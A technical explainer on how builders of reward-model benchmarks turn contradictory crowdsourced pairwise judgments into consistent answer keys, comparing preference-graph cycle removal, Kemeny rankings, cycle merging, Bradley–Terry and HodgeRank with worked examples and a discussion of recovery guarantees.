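# Cleaning crowdsourced pairwise judgments with preference graphs to build reward-model benchmarks

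## Pairwise judgments, reward-model benchmarks and the contradictions in their labels

Some builders of reward-model benchmarks now use preference-graph denoising, a procedure that turns contradictory comparisons into one consistent ranking. A reward model predicts which of several AI-written answers people would like best. Testing one requires an answer key, which often comes from a crowd of people who compare two answers at a time and pick one. Their pooled choices tend to contradict each other. For example, A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, and no ranking fits all three results.

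### What a reward model does

A reward model takes a prompt and a response (one candidate answer to that prompt) and returns a single number, the score. A higher score is a prediction that people are more likely to prefer that response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of reward models: training language models to write responses that score well (reinforcement learning from human feedback), filtering training data by score, and generating several responses to a question and keeping the top-scoring one.

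The numbers themselves come from comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the usual training objective from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. That model gives each item a strength and works out from the strengths how likely one item is to beat another. With *r* for the score of a response:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the first response a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give it the same chance, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

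If a reward model gives every response a number and scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C. Human labels can instead form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Every such model will then get at least one of the labels in the cycle wrong.

### How a benchmark scores it

A reward-model benchmark is a set of prompts and responses with labels that mark the better response. In the simplest format, each prompt comes with two responses, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and the reward model gets a point when it scores the chosen one higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes RewardBench, the first such benchmark, and PPE Preference as using this format. PPE Preference has 16,000 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers. Random guessing scores 50% on such a test. Malik and colleagues made the task harder by setting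 one chosen response against three rejected ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%.

Most of the labels in *RewardBench 2* rest on checks of correctness, such as a short program that verifies that an answer avoids the letter "u". Malik and colleagues preferred such checks partly because human preferences are subjective. That subjectivity also means that a benchmark of human preference has no firmer basis for its labels than its judges' opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people give these judgments under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The chosen response is also only the best of those shown, as Lambert notes, and all of them may be wrong.

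Where a benchmark ranks more than two responses per prompt, three measures are in common use.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the key. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's top-scored response is also ranked first in the key. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

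Suppose the key for one prompt ranks four responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Here are two reward models on the resulting six pairs:

| Reward model's order | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 = 83% | miss | (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67 |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 = 50% | hit | (3 − 3) / 6 = 0 |

Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. *RMGAP* (2026) treats best-of-N as stricter than pairwise accuracy because a single wrong comparison fails the prompt. This is true when every pair includes the preferred response, as in that benchmark. But when the pairs come from a full ranking, as in the table, a model can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

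Which reward model ranks higher can depend on the measure, even before anyone cleans the labels. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on MR²Bench-Video, a benchmark of crowd-judged answers to questions about videos. IXC-2.5-Reward beat Skywork-VL-Reward on best-of-4 accuracy, 48.7% to 46.7%, but lost on pairwise accuracy, 74.0% to 74.4%. Neither lead means much, since the first amounts to about ten questions out of 495 and the second is a smaller percentage gap.

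### Why judges compare two responses at a time

Lambert's basic reason for collecting preferences is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most readers will have an answer, but few could defend a score of 7 out of 10 for either poem.

Another problem with scores is that people use scales differently. One judge's 3 is another's 4, so their average reflects the judges' habits as well as the quality of the work. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and chose between pairs of the same paintings. Agreement among the experts (Kendall's W, where 1 means that all produced the same ranking) was 0.795 for the pairwise choices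 and 0.697 for the ratings. It was still higher for the pairwise choices when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

These were experts looking at art, though, not crowdworkers reading AI output. Zhao and colleagues also first turned each expert's choices into a ranking with Elo, the chess rating system, which removes any contradictions among them. The higher figure therefore shows that the experts' rankings were similar, but not that any one expert's choices were consistent.

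*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can be cheaper and easier to give than a comparison, but that comparisons are much better for ordering close contenders.

Pairwise comparison's main drawback is the number of judgments it requires. Four responses make 6 pairs, ten make 45, and nineteen make 171. A builder divides this work among many people, and usually nobody sees the whole set. A person who ranks four responses at once cannot contradict herself, but six separate two-way questions allow 64 patterns of answers. Only 24 of those correspond to a ranking, and the other 40 contain a contradiction.

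### The preference graph

Drawing the judgments helps show where the contradictions lie. Suppose five people judge each pair of four responses, A, B, C and D. Four prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A. All five prefer each of A, B and C to D.

A preference graph has a node for each response and an edge for each compared pair, drawn as an arrow from the preferred response to the other one. Here, the arrows between A, B and C form a loop, and each of the three has an arrow pointing to D.

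Each edge carries a weight, the margin, which is the votes for one response minus the votes for the other. Here the margins are 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C, 1 for C over A, and 5 for each edge into D. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, write the same thing as a sum over judges:

w(u, v) = Σ_i [ s_i(u, v) − s_i(v, u) ]

where s_i(u, v) is judge i's score for u over v. An edge exists only where the sum is positive, so a tied vote leaves no edge. (Their judges are language models, but the definition works just as well for people.) The margin throws some information away. A vote of 3 to 2 and a vote of 30 to 29 both give a margin of 1.

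Preferences are transitive if A over B and B over C imply A over C. The triangle of A over B, B over C and C over A violates this. It is a cycle, meaning a chain of preferences that returns to its start. A directed graph without cycles is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A DAG always allows at least one ranking in which every edge points from a higher response to a lower one, but a graph with a cycle allows none. In the triangle, whichever response is ranked first has lost to one of the others.

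Deleting the edge from C to A leaves a DAG with the ranking A, B, C, D. Deleting the edge from A to B instead leaves one with the ranking B, C, A, D. With the same votes, either A or B can therefore rank first, depending on which edge is deleted.

### Three ways to get a contradiction

The simplest source of contradictions is a slip, when somebody misreads a response, clicks the wrong button or gets tired. Suppose a judge with a firm order over ten responses labels all 45 pairs and slips once. If the slip reverses one of the 9 pairs of neighbours in her order, her labels form a different consistent ranking and the error can't be detected from them. A slip on any of the other 36 pairs creates a cycle. Cycles are therefore a fairly sensitive sign of slips, but a graph without cycles may still contain errors.

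The same arithmetic applies to results from Hu and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sets of ten responses to compare in pairs, and found cycles in 64% of the graphs for programming tasks and 38% of those for mathematics problems. A judge with a consistent ranking of the ten responses that erred independently on 3% of pairs would produce a cycle about two times in three. Even the programming figure could therefore come from a low error rate, though the results do not prove that GPT-4o erred so rarely or that it had a consistent ranking to begin with.

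A judge may also have preferences that really are intransitive. Suppose she picks the more accurate of two responses unless the difference is small, in which case she picks the more readable one. Response A is the most accurate and the least readable, C is the least accurate and the most readable, and B is between them on both. She prefers B to A and C to B, because each time the difference in accuracy is small and the response she picks is easier to read. But she prefers A to C, because the difference in accuracy between those two is too large to ignore. Her choices form a cycle even though she applied her rule correctly every time, and she would make the same choices if she repeated the task.

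The remaining source is disagreement between people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts differences in expertise and in values among the things that preference labels reflect, alongside ambiguity and fatigue. Often disagreement merely shrinks a margin, from 5–0 to 3–2, say. But it can also produce a cycle out of nothing but consistent judges, a fact that the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and political philosopher, published in 1785. His example needs three people:

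| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each pair is decided 2 to 1, so the majority preferences form a cycle, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. A cycle in a pooled graph therefore need not mean that anyone made a mistake.

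Adding more people does not necessarily remove the cycle either. If 300 people split evenly among the same three orders, every pair goes 200 to 100, so the cycle remains and the margin of 100 now looks like solid evidence. More judgments tend to cancel out random errors but not a real division of opinion.

How often this happens depends on how opinions are spread. If all six rankings of three options were equally common, a large group's majority votes would form a cycle a little under 9% of the time, and the chance rises with the number of options. Real elections produce such cycles much more rarely because voters' rankings are not evenly spread. In crowdsourcing, each of the three people may judge only one pair. If person 1 compares A with B, person 2 compares B with C, and person 3 compares C with A, their honest answers still form the same cycle.

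Nobody can tell from the pooled graph alone which of these sources produced a cycle, because they all look the same there. Asking the same person again would help, because slips tend to disappear on a second try, while a settled intransitive preference comes back. Drawing a separate graph for each judge would also help, provided each had judged enough pairs to form a cycle. Benchmark builders explain their cycles differently. *Cheems* (2025), which presents CheemsBench, a human-labelled benchmark for Chinese reward models, attributes conflicts to ambiguous preferences and annotation errors. Yang and colleagues attribute theirs to disagreement among annotators, and Hu and colleagues treat cycles as noise. The explanation matters because removing an error brings the answer key closer to what people prefer, whereas removing one edge of Condorcet's cycle overrules a majority.

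### Two rankings

Two different rankings are at stake in a benchmark of this kind. One is the ranking of responses to a prompt, which becomes the answer key. The other is the ranking of reward models by their scores against that key, in other words the leaderboard. Kendall's tau can serve for either: it can compare a reward model's order of responses with the key, or one leaderboard with another. (The "model ranking" in Hu and colleagues' experiments is neither of these. It orders the language models that wrote the responses.)

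Cleaning directly changes only the key, and on many prompts this doesn't affect the order of the reward models. In the earlier example, where A, B and C form a triangle with D below it, suppose one reward model scores A highest and another scores B highest. The first model earns the point for best-of-4 accuracy if cleaning makes A the best response, and the second earns it if cleaning makes B the best. If both models had scored A highest, they would have gained or missed the point together, and the gap between them would have stayed the same. Cleaning can change the order of reward models only if it alters the key on prompts where the models disagree, and if those changes favour one model often enough to close its gap to the next.

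## How a preference graph is cleaned, step by step

PGED, the cleaning algorithm of Hu and colleagues, adds up the judges' votes, deletes edges until no cycle remains, and ranks the responses using the remaining graph. Other methods merge the responses on a cycle into a tie, or give each response a score and delete nothing. The methods can rank different responses first, even when they start from the same votes.

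Here is an example small enough to check by hand. Five annotators each have a firm order over four responses:

| Annotator | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 5 | C, A, D, B |

Each annotator compares all six pairs and answers in line with their own order. A beats B by 4 votes to 1, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 3 to 2. A beats D by 5 to 0, while B and C each beat D by 4 to 1. The margins are therefore:

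- A over B: 3
- B over C: 1
- C over A: 1
- A over D: 5
- B over D: 3
- C over D: 3

As in the earlier four-response example, A, B and C form a cycle, and D ranks below them. This time, two edges of the cycle have the same weight, and no annotator made a careless mistake.

### Adding up the votes

Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026), the published version of their paper, start with a plain sum over judges:

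w(u, v) = Σ_i w_i(u, v)

where w_i(u, v) is the number of times judge i picked u over v. They ignore ties. Language-model judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so each judge sees every pair in both orders.

A builder who trusts some judges more than others can multiply each judge's votes by a weight. Hu and colleagues tried weights proportional to how often each judge picked a correct response. Their judges were three small models, and the weights were nearly equal, at 0.322, 0.326 and 0.352. To set such weights for a crowd of people, a builder would first need test questions with known answers.

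PGED adds the graphs together first and then cleans the total. The alternative is to clean each judge's graph separately, turn each into a ranking and then combine the rankings. Hu and colleagues argue that the alternative loses information, because a ranking doesn't show how strong each preference was. In the example, cleaning the graphs separately would change nothing, because none of the five annotators contradicts themselves and the cycle appears only when their graphs are added together.

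### Choosing which edges to delete

A feedback arc set is a set of edges whose removal leaves no cycle. PGED aims for the one with the least total weight:

R* = the set R that minimises Σ w(u, v) over the edges in R, provided that the graph without R has no cycle

The idea is that an edge with a small margin has less support, so deleting it overrules fewer people. D has no outgoing edges and can't be on a cycle. The only cycle is the triangle, and one deletion breaks it:

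| Deleted edge | Weight | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 1 | A, B, C, D |
| B over C | 1 | C, A, B, D |
| A over B | 3 | B, C, A, D |

The minimum-weight rule excludes the last option but leaves the other two tied. A is the best response in one and C in the other, so the label depends on how the tie is broken. Ties are likely when few people judge each pair, because five votes, for example, can only give a margin of 1, 3 or 5.

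A graph from Hu and colleagues' experiments raises a similar problem. Three language models compared ten answers to a programming problem, numbered 0 to 9, and the resulting graph contained several cycles. Hu and colleagues list three: one in which 9 beats 4, 4 beats 3, and 3 beats 9, a longer one that also passes through 2, and another that passes through 7. They removed every cycle by deleting the edge from 4 to 3, and they write that no other single deletion would have done so. But the three listed cycles also share the edge from 9 to 4, so deleting that edge would break all three as well. The claim can hold only if the graph has other cycles that they don't list. The choice of edge determines whether response 4 ranks below both 3 and 9, as it does after Hu and colleagues' deletion, or above both.

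### The same answer as Kemeny's ranking

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a way to combine several judges' rankings into one. The disagreement between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, and the Kemeny ranking has the smallest total disagreement with the judges' rankings.

In the example, the ranking A, B, C, D disagrees with the five annotators on 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 pairs, a total of 8. The ranking C, A, B, D disagrees with them on 2, 3, 2, 0 and 1 pairs, also a total of 8. Each of the other 22 possible rankings has a total of at least 9. The two best rankings are necessarily the same two that the minimum feedback arc set gave.

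Take any pair where u beats v by a margin of m. A ranking with u above v disagrees only with the minority who voted for v. A ranking with v above u disagrees with the majority instead, which adds m disagreements. Summed over all pairs:

total disagreements = all minority votes + the margins of the edges that the ranking reverses

In the example, the minority votes total 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 7 for every ranking, so only the second term depends on the ranking. Minimizing that term means finding an order whose backward edges have the least total weight. Those edges form a minimum feedback arc set.

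The two versions of the paper define an edge's weight differently, but the best rankings are the same under both. The longer version defines the weight as a margin. The formula in the published version counts the votes for each direction separately, so the example would have an edge of weight 4 from A to B and another of weight 1 from B to A. Those two edges form a cycle, so cleaning has to delete one of them. Counting separately adds the example's 7 minority votes to the deleted weight for every ranking, which leaves their order unchanged.

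The equivalence fails if a builder ignores the margins and gives every edge a weight of 1. Deleting the fewest edges then means overturning the fewest majorities. In the example, all three deletions would tie, and even B could come first. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses equal weights in a method for training language models, where a single AI judge gives one verdict per pair.

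### Why an exact solution is hard, and when it isn't

Richard Karp proved in 1972 that finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the running time growing very rapidly as the graph grows. Checking every possible order means trying 24 orders for four responses, 3.6 million for ten and about 10^17 for nineteen.

Benchmarks, though, usually have few enough responses per prompt that this difficulty doesn't matter. An exact method can build the ranking from the top and store only the lowest-penalty ordering of each subset of responses. This is enough because the penalty for adding the next response depends on which responses are above it, not on their order. Ten responses have 1,024 subsets and nineteen have 524,288, which an ordinary computer can work through in seconds. The difficulty matters when ranking hundreds of items in a single graph, but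 it doesn't justify an approximate answer key for prompts with five or ten responses each.

PGED nevertheless uses an approximate method, which Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and W. F. Smyth published in 1993. It builds an order from both ends:

1. While some response has no outgoing edges, put it in the last free place and remove it from the graph with all its edges.
2. While some response has no incoming edges, put it in the first free place and remove it in the same way.
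3. If any responses remain, work out for each one the weight of its outgoing edges minus the weight of its incoming edges. Put the response with the highest result in the first free place, remove it and go back to step 1.
4. Once every response has a place, delete each edge of the original graph that points from a lower place to a higher one.

In the example, D has no outgoing edges, so it goes last. Among the remaining nodes, outgoing minus incoming weight is 3 − 1 = 2 for A, 1 − 1 = 0 for C and 1 − 3 = −2 for B, so A goes first. Only the edge from B to C is left. C now has no outgoing edges, so it goes third and B goes second. The order is A, B, C, D, and the only backward edge is the one from C to A.

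This ranking is tied for best with one other, but the builder isn't told about the tie or that the other ranking puts a different response first.

Liu and colleagues, who use the same heuristic, report that it takes less than a millisecond for up to eight responses, while the AI judge takes one to ten seconds to make the comparisons.

Its worst-case guarantee is much weaker. For a graph with n nodes and m edges of equal weight, Eades, Lin and Smyth proved that it deletes at most m/2 − n/6 edges. With ten responses and all 45 pairs, that allows as many as 20 deletions. This is only slightly better than picking a random order and reversing it if necessary, which always keeps at least half the edges. When edges have different weights, the method still deletes at most half of the total weight. The results in step 3 add up to zero across the remaining responses, so the highest can't be negative,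 and each choice therefore keeps at least as much weight as it deletes. Neither bound guarantees that the deleted weight is close to the minimum.

The heuristic can fail even with only three responses. Suppose seven people vote on each pair, with different people for each, and A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 7 to 0, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The margins are 3, 7 and 1. The best deletion is C over A, which has the smallest margin and leaves the order A, B, C. In step 3, however, B has 7 − 3 = 4 and A has only 3 − 1 = 2, so the heuristic puts B first. It ends with B, C, A, which places A last instead of first and deletes A over B, a margin of 3 instead of 1.

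### From a graph without cycles to a ranking

The cleaned graph is a DAG, but a benchmark needs a ranking. PGED counts each response's descendants, meaning the responses that can be reached from it by following edges:

desc(v) = the number of responses u with a path from v to u

A response with more descendants ranks higher. Once the edge from C to A is deleted, A reaches B, C and D, B reaches C and D, C reaches only D, and D reaches nothing. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, D. A ranks above C because A is preferred to B and B to C, although three of the five annotators preferred C to A.

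Liu and colleagues instead score each item by its wins minus its losses in the cleaned graph. A scores 2, B 1, C 0 and D −3, which is the same order here.

If annotators compare every pair and no vote is tied, an exact solution leaves only one possible order. In a best ranking, each response must beat the one directly below it, because otherwise swapping the two would improve the ranking. These wins form a chain through all the responses, which fixes their order.

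Real graphs often have gaps because a tied vote leaves no edge and some builders don't ask about every pair. Hu and colleagues suggest showing judges only 30% or 50% of the pairs. They pick half of those at random and the rest where the outcome is hardest to predict from the judgments so far. A graph with gaps can have many topological orders, meaning rankings in which every edge points downwards.

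Suppose the builder in the example decides that a vote of 3 to 2 is too close to count. B over C and C over A both disappear. What remains is A over B, and each of A, B and C over D. Three rankings fit these edges equally well:

- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D
- C, A, B, D

PGED would still return one of them. A has two descendants, and B and C have one each, so A comes first. PGED breaks the tie between B and C "lexicographically", or alphabetically by name, so B goes above C. If responses are named after the language models that wrote them, this rule could favour the same model across prompts.

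The descendant count can also impose an order that the judgments don't support, even when there is no tie. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, that D beats E, and that nobody compares a response from one group with one from the other. Ten rankings of the five responses fit these results. PGED ranks A above D because A has two descendants and D has one, but A's count is higher only because its group is larger.

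Merge sort, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues compare with PGED, can produce a ranking without encountering a contradiction. It sorts the responses in pairs and then merges the sorted pairs, skipping any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. Given the example's majority votes and the starting order A, B, C, D, it makes five comparisons, never compares B with C, and returns C, A, B, D. From the starting order B, C, A, D, it never compares A with C and returns A, B, C, D. Each run looks consistent because it skips a comparison that would have exposed the cycle.

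### Merging a cycle into a tie

Instead of deleting an edge, a builder can accept that the votes don't settle the order. The human-labelled benchmark in *Cheems* uses cycle merging, which works as follows:

1. Draw an edge for each annotation. If an annotator calls two responses equal, draw an edge in both directions.
2. Search for a cycle and replace all the responses on it with a single node that inherits their edges to everything else.
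3. Repeat until no cycle remains.
4. Give the top rank to every node without incoming edges, remove those nodes, give the next rank to those that now have none, and so on.

In the example's majority graph, this step ties A, B and C and places all three above D. It uses no tie-break, and relabelling the responses wouldn't change the result. However, only three of the six pairs, those that include D, can still be used to test a reward model. The prompt also no longer has a single best response, so best-of-4 accuracy would need a rule for ties.

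The lost pairs include A over B, even though four of the five annotators agreed on it. Cycle merging can discard many more comparisons in larger graphs. If ten responses have a consistent order, except that the last beats the first by 3 votes to 2, all ten are on a common cycle. Cycle merging then declares them all tied and discards 45 comparisons because of one close vote. Deleting the weak edge would have kept the other 44.

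The result also depends on whether the builder takes majorities before merging. *Cheems* draws an edge for each individual annotation, so when two annotators disagree about a pair, they create edges in both directions and the pair becomes a tie. In the example, annotator 5 puts D above B, annotator 2 puts D above C, and annotator 3 puts B above A. With one edge per annotation, cycles connect all four responses, so they all tie and no pair is left to test. Extra annotators can tie more responses together under this rule but can never separate tied ones, so more votes make the answer key coarser. With majority voting, more votes usually make it more reliable.

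CheemsBench limits the damage by collecting few judgments per pair. Each prompt has five responses and five tasks, and in each task an annotator orders three neighbouring responses. Annotators therefore compare each pair only once or twice.

As a side effect, the last step also treats responses ranked in the same round as equal, even if nobody compared them. "Equal" in the final key can therefore mean that the annotators contradicted each other, saw no difference, or never saw the pair.

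### Giving every response a score

The remaining methods don't look for cycles. The simplest counts the votes each response won. In the example, A has 4 + 2 + 5 = 11, B has 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, C has 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and D has 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the ranking is A, C, B, D.

That ranking differs from both Kemeny rankings. It reverses two majorities, C over A and B over C, and has 9 disagreements with the annotators, while each Kemeny ranking has 8. A comes out ahead because it beat B and D by large margins. Counting votes therefore orders the responses in the cycle using the size of every win, including wins over responses outside the cycle.

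The Bradley–Terry model gives the same ranking here. At the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair received the same number of votes, these strengths therefore rank the responses by total wins. With D's strength set to 0, the fitted strengths in the example are 2.30 for A, 1.82 for C and 1.59 for B.

Since one score per item can't reproduce a cycle, the fit matches some votes poorly. It implies that A beats C 62% of the time, although only 40% of the annotators preferred A.

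When some responses face stronger opponents than others, vote totals underrate those with the stronger opponents, and Bradley–Terry has the clear advantage of correcting for this. But if a response wins every vote, its estimated strength grows without limit, because a higher strength always fits its record better. This can easily happen with five votes per pair, so builders usually add a penalty for extreme strengths.

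HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), also gives each response a score, but it measures how badly the scores fit. It chooses scores s whose differences come as close as possible to the margins:

minimise Σ (s_u − s_v − w(u, v))²

The scores generalise the Borda count to data with missing pairs and uneven numbers of votes. The Borda count is a voting rule that, in a case like this, amounts to counting won votes. When annotators compare every pair, each score is the response's net margin divided by the number of responses. A has (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, B has 0.25, C has 0.75 and D has −2.75. The order is again A, C, B, D.

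What the scores can't explain is the residual:

| Pair | Margin | Difference in scores | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C over A | 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| A over D | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| B over D | 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| C over D | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The squared residuals add up to 9 and the squared margins to 54, so by this measure about 17% of the data is cyclic. The residuals form two loops, one of 1.5 from A to B to C and back to A, and one of 0.5 from A to D to C and back to A. A builder could use the percentage to decide which prompts to send back to annotators or leave out of the benchmark.

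A graph without a cycle can still have a residual above zero. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by a margin of 1. The order is consistent, but the first two margins imply that A should beat C by 2. HodgeRank gives this graph a residual of 11%, because the residual reflects contradictions in the size of the margins as well as in their direction.

The method also separates local cycles, which it can build from triangles, from what *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* calls the harmonic component. This component can appear only when some comparisons are missing. For example, if annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A but skip the other two pairs, the ring has no triangles that would help locate a contradiction around it.

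### What each method discards and assumes

| Method | Result in the example | Discards | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum feedback arc set (Kemeny) | A, B, C, D or C, A, B, D | The majority verdicts that cost least to overrule | One true order, from which each vote departs with the same probability |
| PGED's heuristic | A, B, C, D | Usually the same, sometimes stronger verdicts | The same, and that the shortcut lands near the minimum |
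| Cycle merging | A, B and C tied, then D | Every comparison within a cycle | Responses on a cycle are about equally good |
| Vote totals, Bradley–Terry | A, C, B, D | Who beat whom, when the design is balanced | One strength per response, with closer pairs harder to judge |
| HodgeRank | A, C, B, D | The residual, after reporting its size | A larger margin means a larger difference in quality |

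The assumption in the first row comes from a statistical reading of Kemeny's rule. If each vote independently reverses the true order with the same probability, below one half, then the order that makes the recorded votes most likely is the one that disagrees with the fewest of them. Liu and colleagues cite a related result for complete rankings, based on Colin Mallows's model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from the true one.

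It is hard to believe that judges are equally likely to err on every pair of responses to a prompt, since people surely confuse two good answers more often than a good answer and gibberish. Bradley–Terry allows for this, but its ranking can contradict more majority votes than necessary. Hu and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for PGED and report gains with AI judges, but the theorem also assumes a true order that the judges see imperfectly.

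The five annotators in the example wanted different things, so no such order exists for them. Deleting an edge or fitting a score still produces a ranking that looks as certain as one from a unanimous crowd. Merging the cycle is more cautious, but it treats the responses as about equally good, and none of the annotators called any two of them equal.

All the methods rank D last when they start from the majority graph, so the three pairs that include D test reward models in the same way whichever method the builder picks. The methods disagree only about the top three places, and best-of-4 accuracy depends entirely on first place.

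## Theory: when removing cycles recovers the true order

Suppose the responses to a prompt have a true order and each judgment reverses it with some probability, the flip rate. Removing cycles then corrects many of the errors between responses that are far apart in that order. It corrects few of the errors between neighbours, and it can't correct a bias that all annotators share. These conclusions come from proofs, worked examples and simulations, not from judgments by people or models.

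### PGED's recovery theorem

Hu and colleagues treat each judge's graph as a damaged copy of a true graph. The true graph is a DAG, and it may leave some pairs unordered, for instance because two responses are equally good. The damage works as follows:

- If u is truly better than v, the judge draws the edge the right way with probability 1 − δ₁ and the wrong way with probability δ₁, which is the flip rate.
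- If the true graph has no edge between u and v, the judge draws none with probability 1 − δ₂, and otherwise picks a direction at random.

All errors are independent, and every judge has the same two error rates. As long as the flip rate is below one half, the theorem states that

P(every true edge survives) ≥ 1 − 2|A| · exp(−Nε²/2) − 2U · exp(−Nε² / (6U²δ₂ + 2Uε))

Here N is the number of judges, each of whom compares every pair. |A| is the number of true edges, U is the number of pairs without a true edge, and ε = 0.5 − δ₁ is how far the flip rate δ₁ is below 0.5. The first subtracted term covers the risk that too many judges get a true edge wrong. The second covers the risk that random choices between unordered responses add up to a large margin. Both terms shrink exponentially as N grows.

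If the true order is complete, U is zero and only the first term matters. At a flip rate of 0.3, ε is 0.2 and Nε²/2 is 0.02N. Four responses have six true edges, so the bound is 1 − 12 · exp(−0.02N). The bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, unless N is at least 125. For nineteen responses, which have 171 true edges, N must be at least 292.

A direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that the bound is loose. The last column gives the number of judgments per pair at which all the majority votes are right 95% of the time.

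| Responses | Bound rises above 0 | Bound reaches 95% | All majorities right, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 275 | 33 |
| 10 | 225 | 375 | 53 |
| 19 | 292 | 442 | 69 |

In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, three models judged ten responses per question. Even at a flip rate of zero, where judges never make a mistake, the bound is positive there only with at least 36 judges, so with three it is negative. The theorem therefore can't explain the gains that Hu and colleagues report. It also applies to an exact minimum feedback arc set, not the greedy heuristic that PGED uses.

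### The guarantee comes from the majority vote

The proof relies on two events. First, the share of wrong votes on every true edge stays within ε/2 of the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.3, at most 40% of the votes on each true edge are then wrong, so the majority is right on every pair that has a true order. Second, the votes on the unordered pairs nearly cancel out.

With a complete true order, there are no unordered pairs, and the first event is enough. If every majority is right, the graph of majorities is the true order, which has no cycles for cleaning to remove. If the graph instead has a separate edge for each direction, cleaning only amounts to taking the majority. So for a complete order, the theorem shows that majority voting works when there are enough votes, but not that removing cycles helps.

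Cleaning matters to the proof when some pairs have no true order. Suppose A is truly better than B, and C has no true order with either. By chance, B may beat C and C may beat A, each by a tiny margin, which creates a cycle. Removing the minimum feedback arc set deletes one of the two weak edges and keeps A over B.

This protection requires very many judgments. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, D is worse, and the annotators have to pick a winner every time, so δ₂ is 1. At a flip rate of 0.3, the bound rises above zero only at about 2,500 judgments per pair. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that D will rank last. The cleaned graph can contain edges that the true graph lacks, so which of A, B and C comes first still depends on chance.

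### One judgment per pair

Benchmark builders usually collect far fewer judgments, so some majorities will be wrong. In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied the extreme case, where each pair is judged only once. They assume that n items have a true order and that each judgment is independently correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ. Their estimate of the true order is the one that contradicts the fewest judgments. Finding it is the minimum feedback arc set problem with equal weights.

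They prove two bounds on the error in this order, both of which hold with high probability when n is large. The items' displacements (how many places each item is from its true position) add up to at most a constant times n, so the average displacement stays bounded however long the list is. No single item is displaced by more than a constant times log n.

Unlike PGED's theorem, this result holds even when some verdicts are wrong. At a flip rate of 0.3, nearly a third of the edges point the wrong way, but the overall order still comes out roughly correct because each item takes part in many comparisons and most of those verdicts are right.

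Counting wins is a less reliable way to find the best item. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, note that the probability that the true best item has the most wins falls roughly as 1/√n.

But the constants are far too large for the result to be much use for a benchmark. At a flip rate of 0.3, the condition in the 2007 proof allows an average displacement of about 260 places. A completely reversed list of n items has an average displacement of n/2, so even a reversed list satisfies the guarantee if it has fewer than about 520 items.

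No method can be expected to recover the exact order because, as Braverman and Mossel point out, there is only one noisy judgment to determine which of two adjacent items is better. This also limits recovery in small graphs. When every pair has a winner, each response in a minimum-penalty ranking beats the one below it, so the ranking can be the true order only if the majority is right for every pair of true neighbours. With one judgment per pair and a flip rate of 0.3, this condition holds with probability 0.7³ = 34% for four responses and 0.7⁹ = 4% for ten.

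Five judgments per pair help, because they reduce the chance of a wrong majority from 30% to about 16%:

| Responses | Majority graph is already the true order | Most that cleaning could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 20% |
| 19 | practically 0 | 4% |

The gap between the two columns is the most that cleaning can improve the chance of recovering the exact order. For ten responses, cleaning could raise that chance from almost zero to one in five, so the exact order would remain unlikely even with the best possible cleaning.

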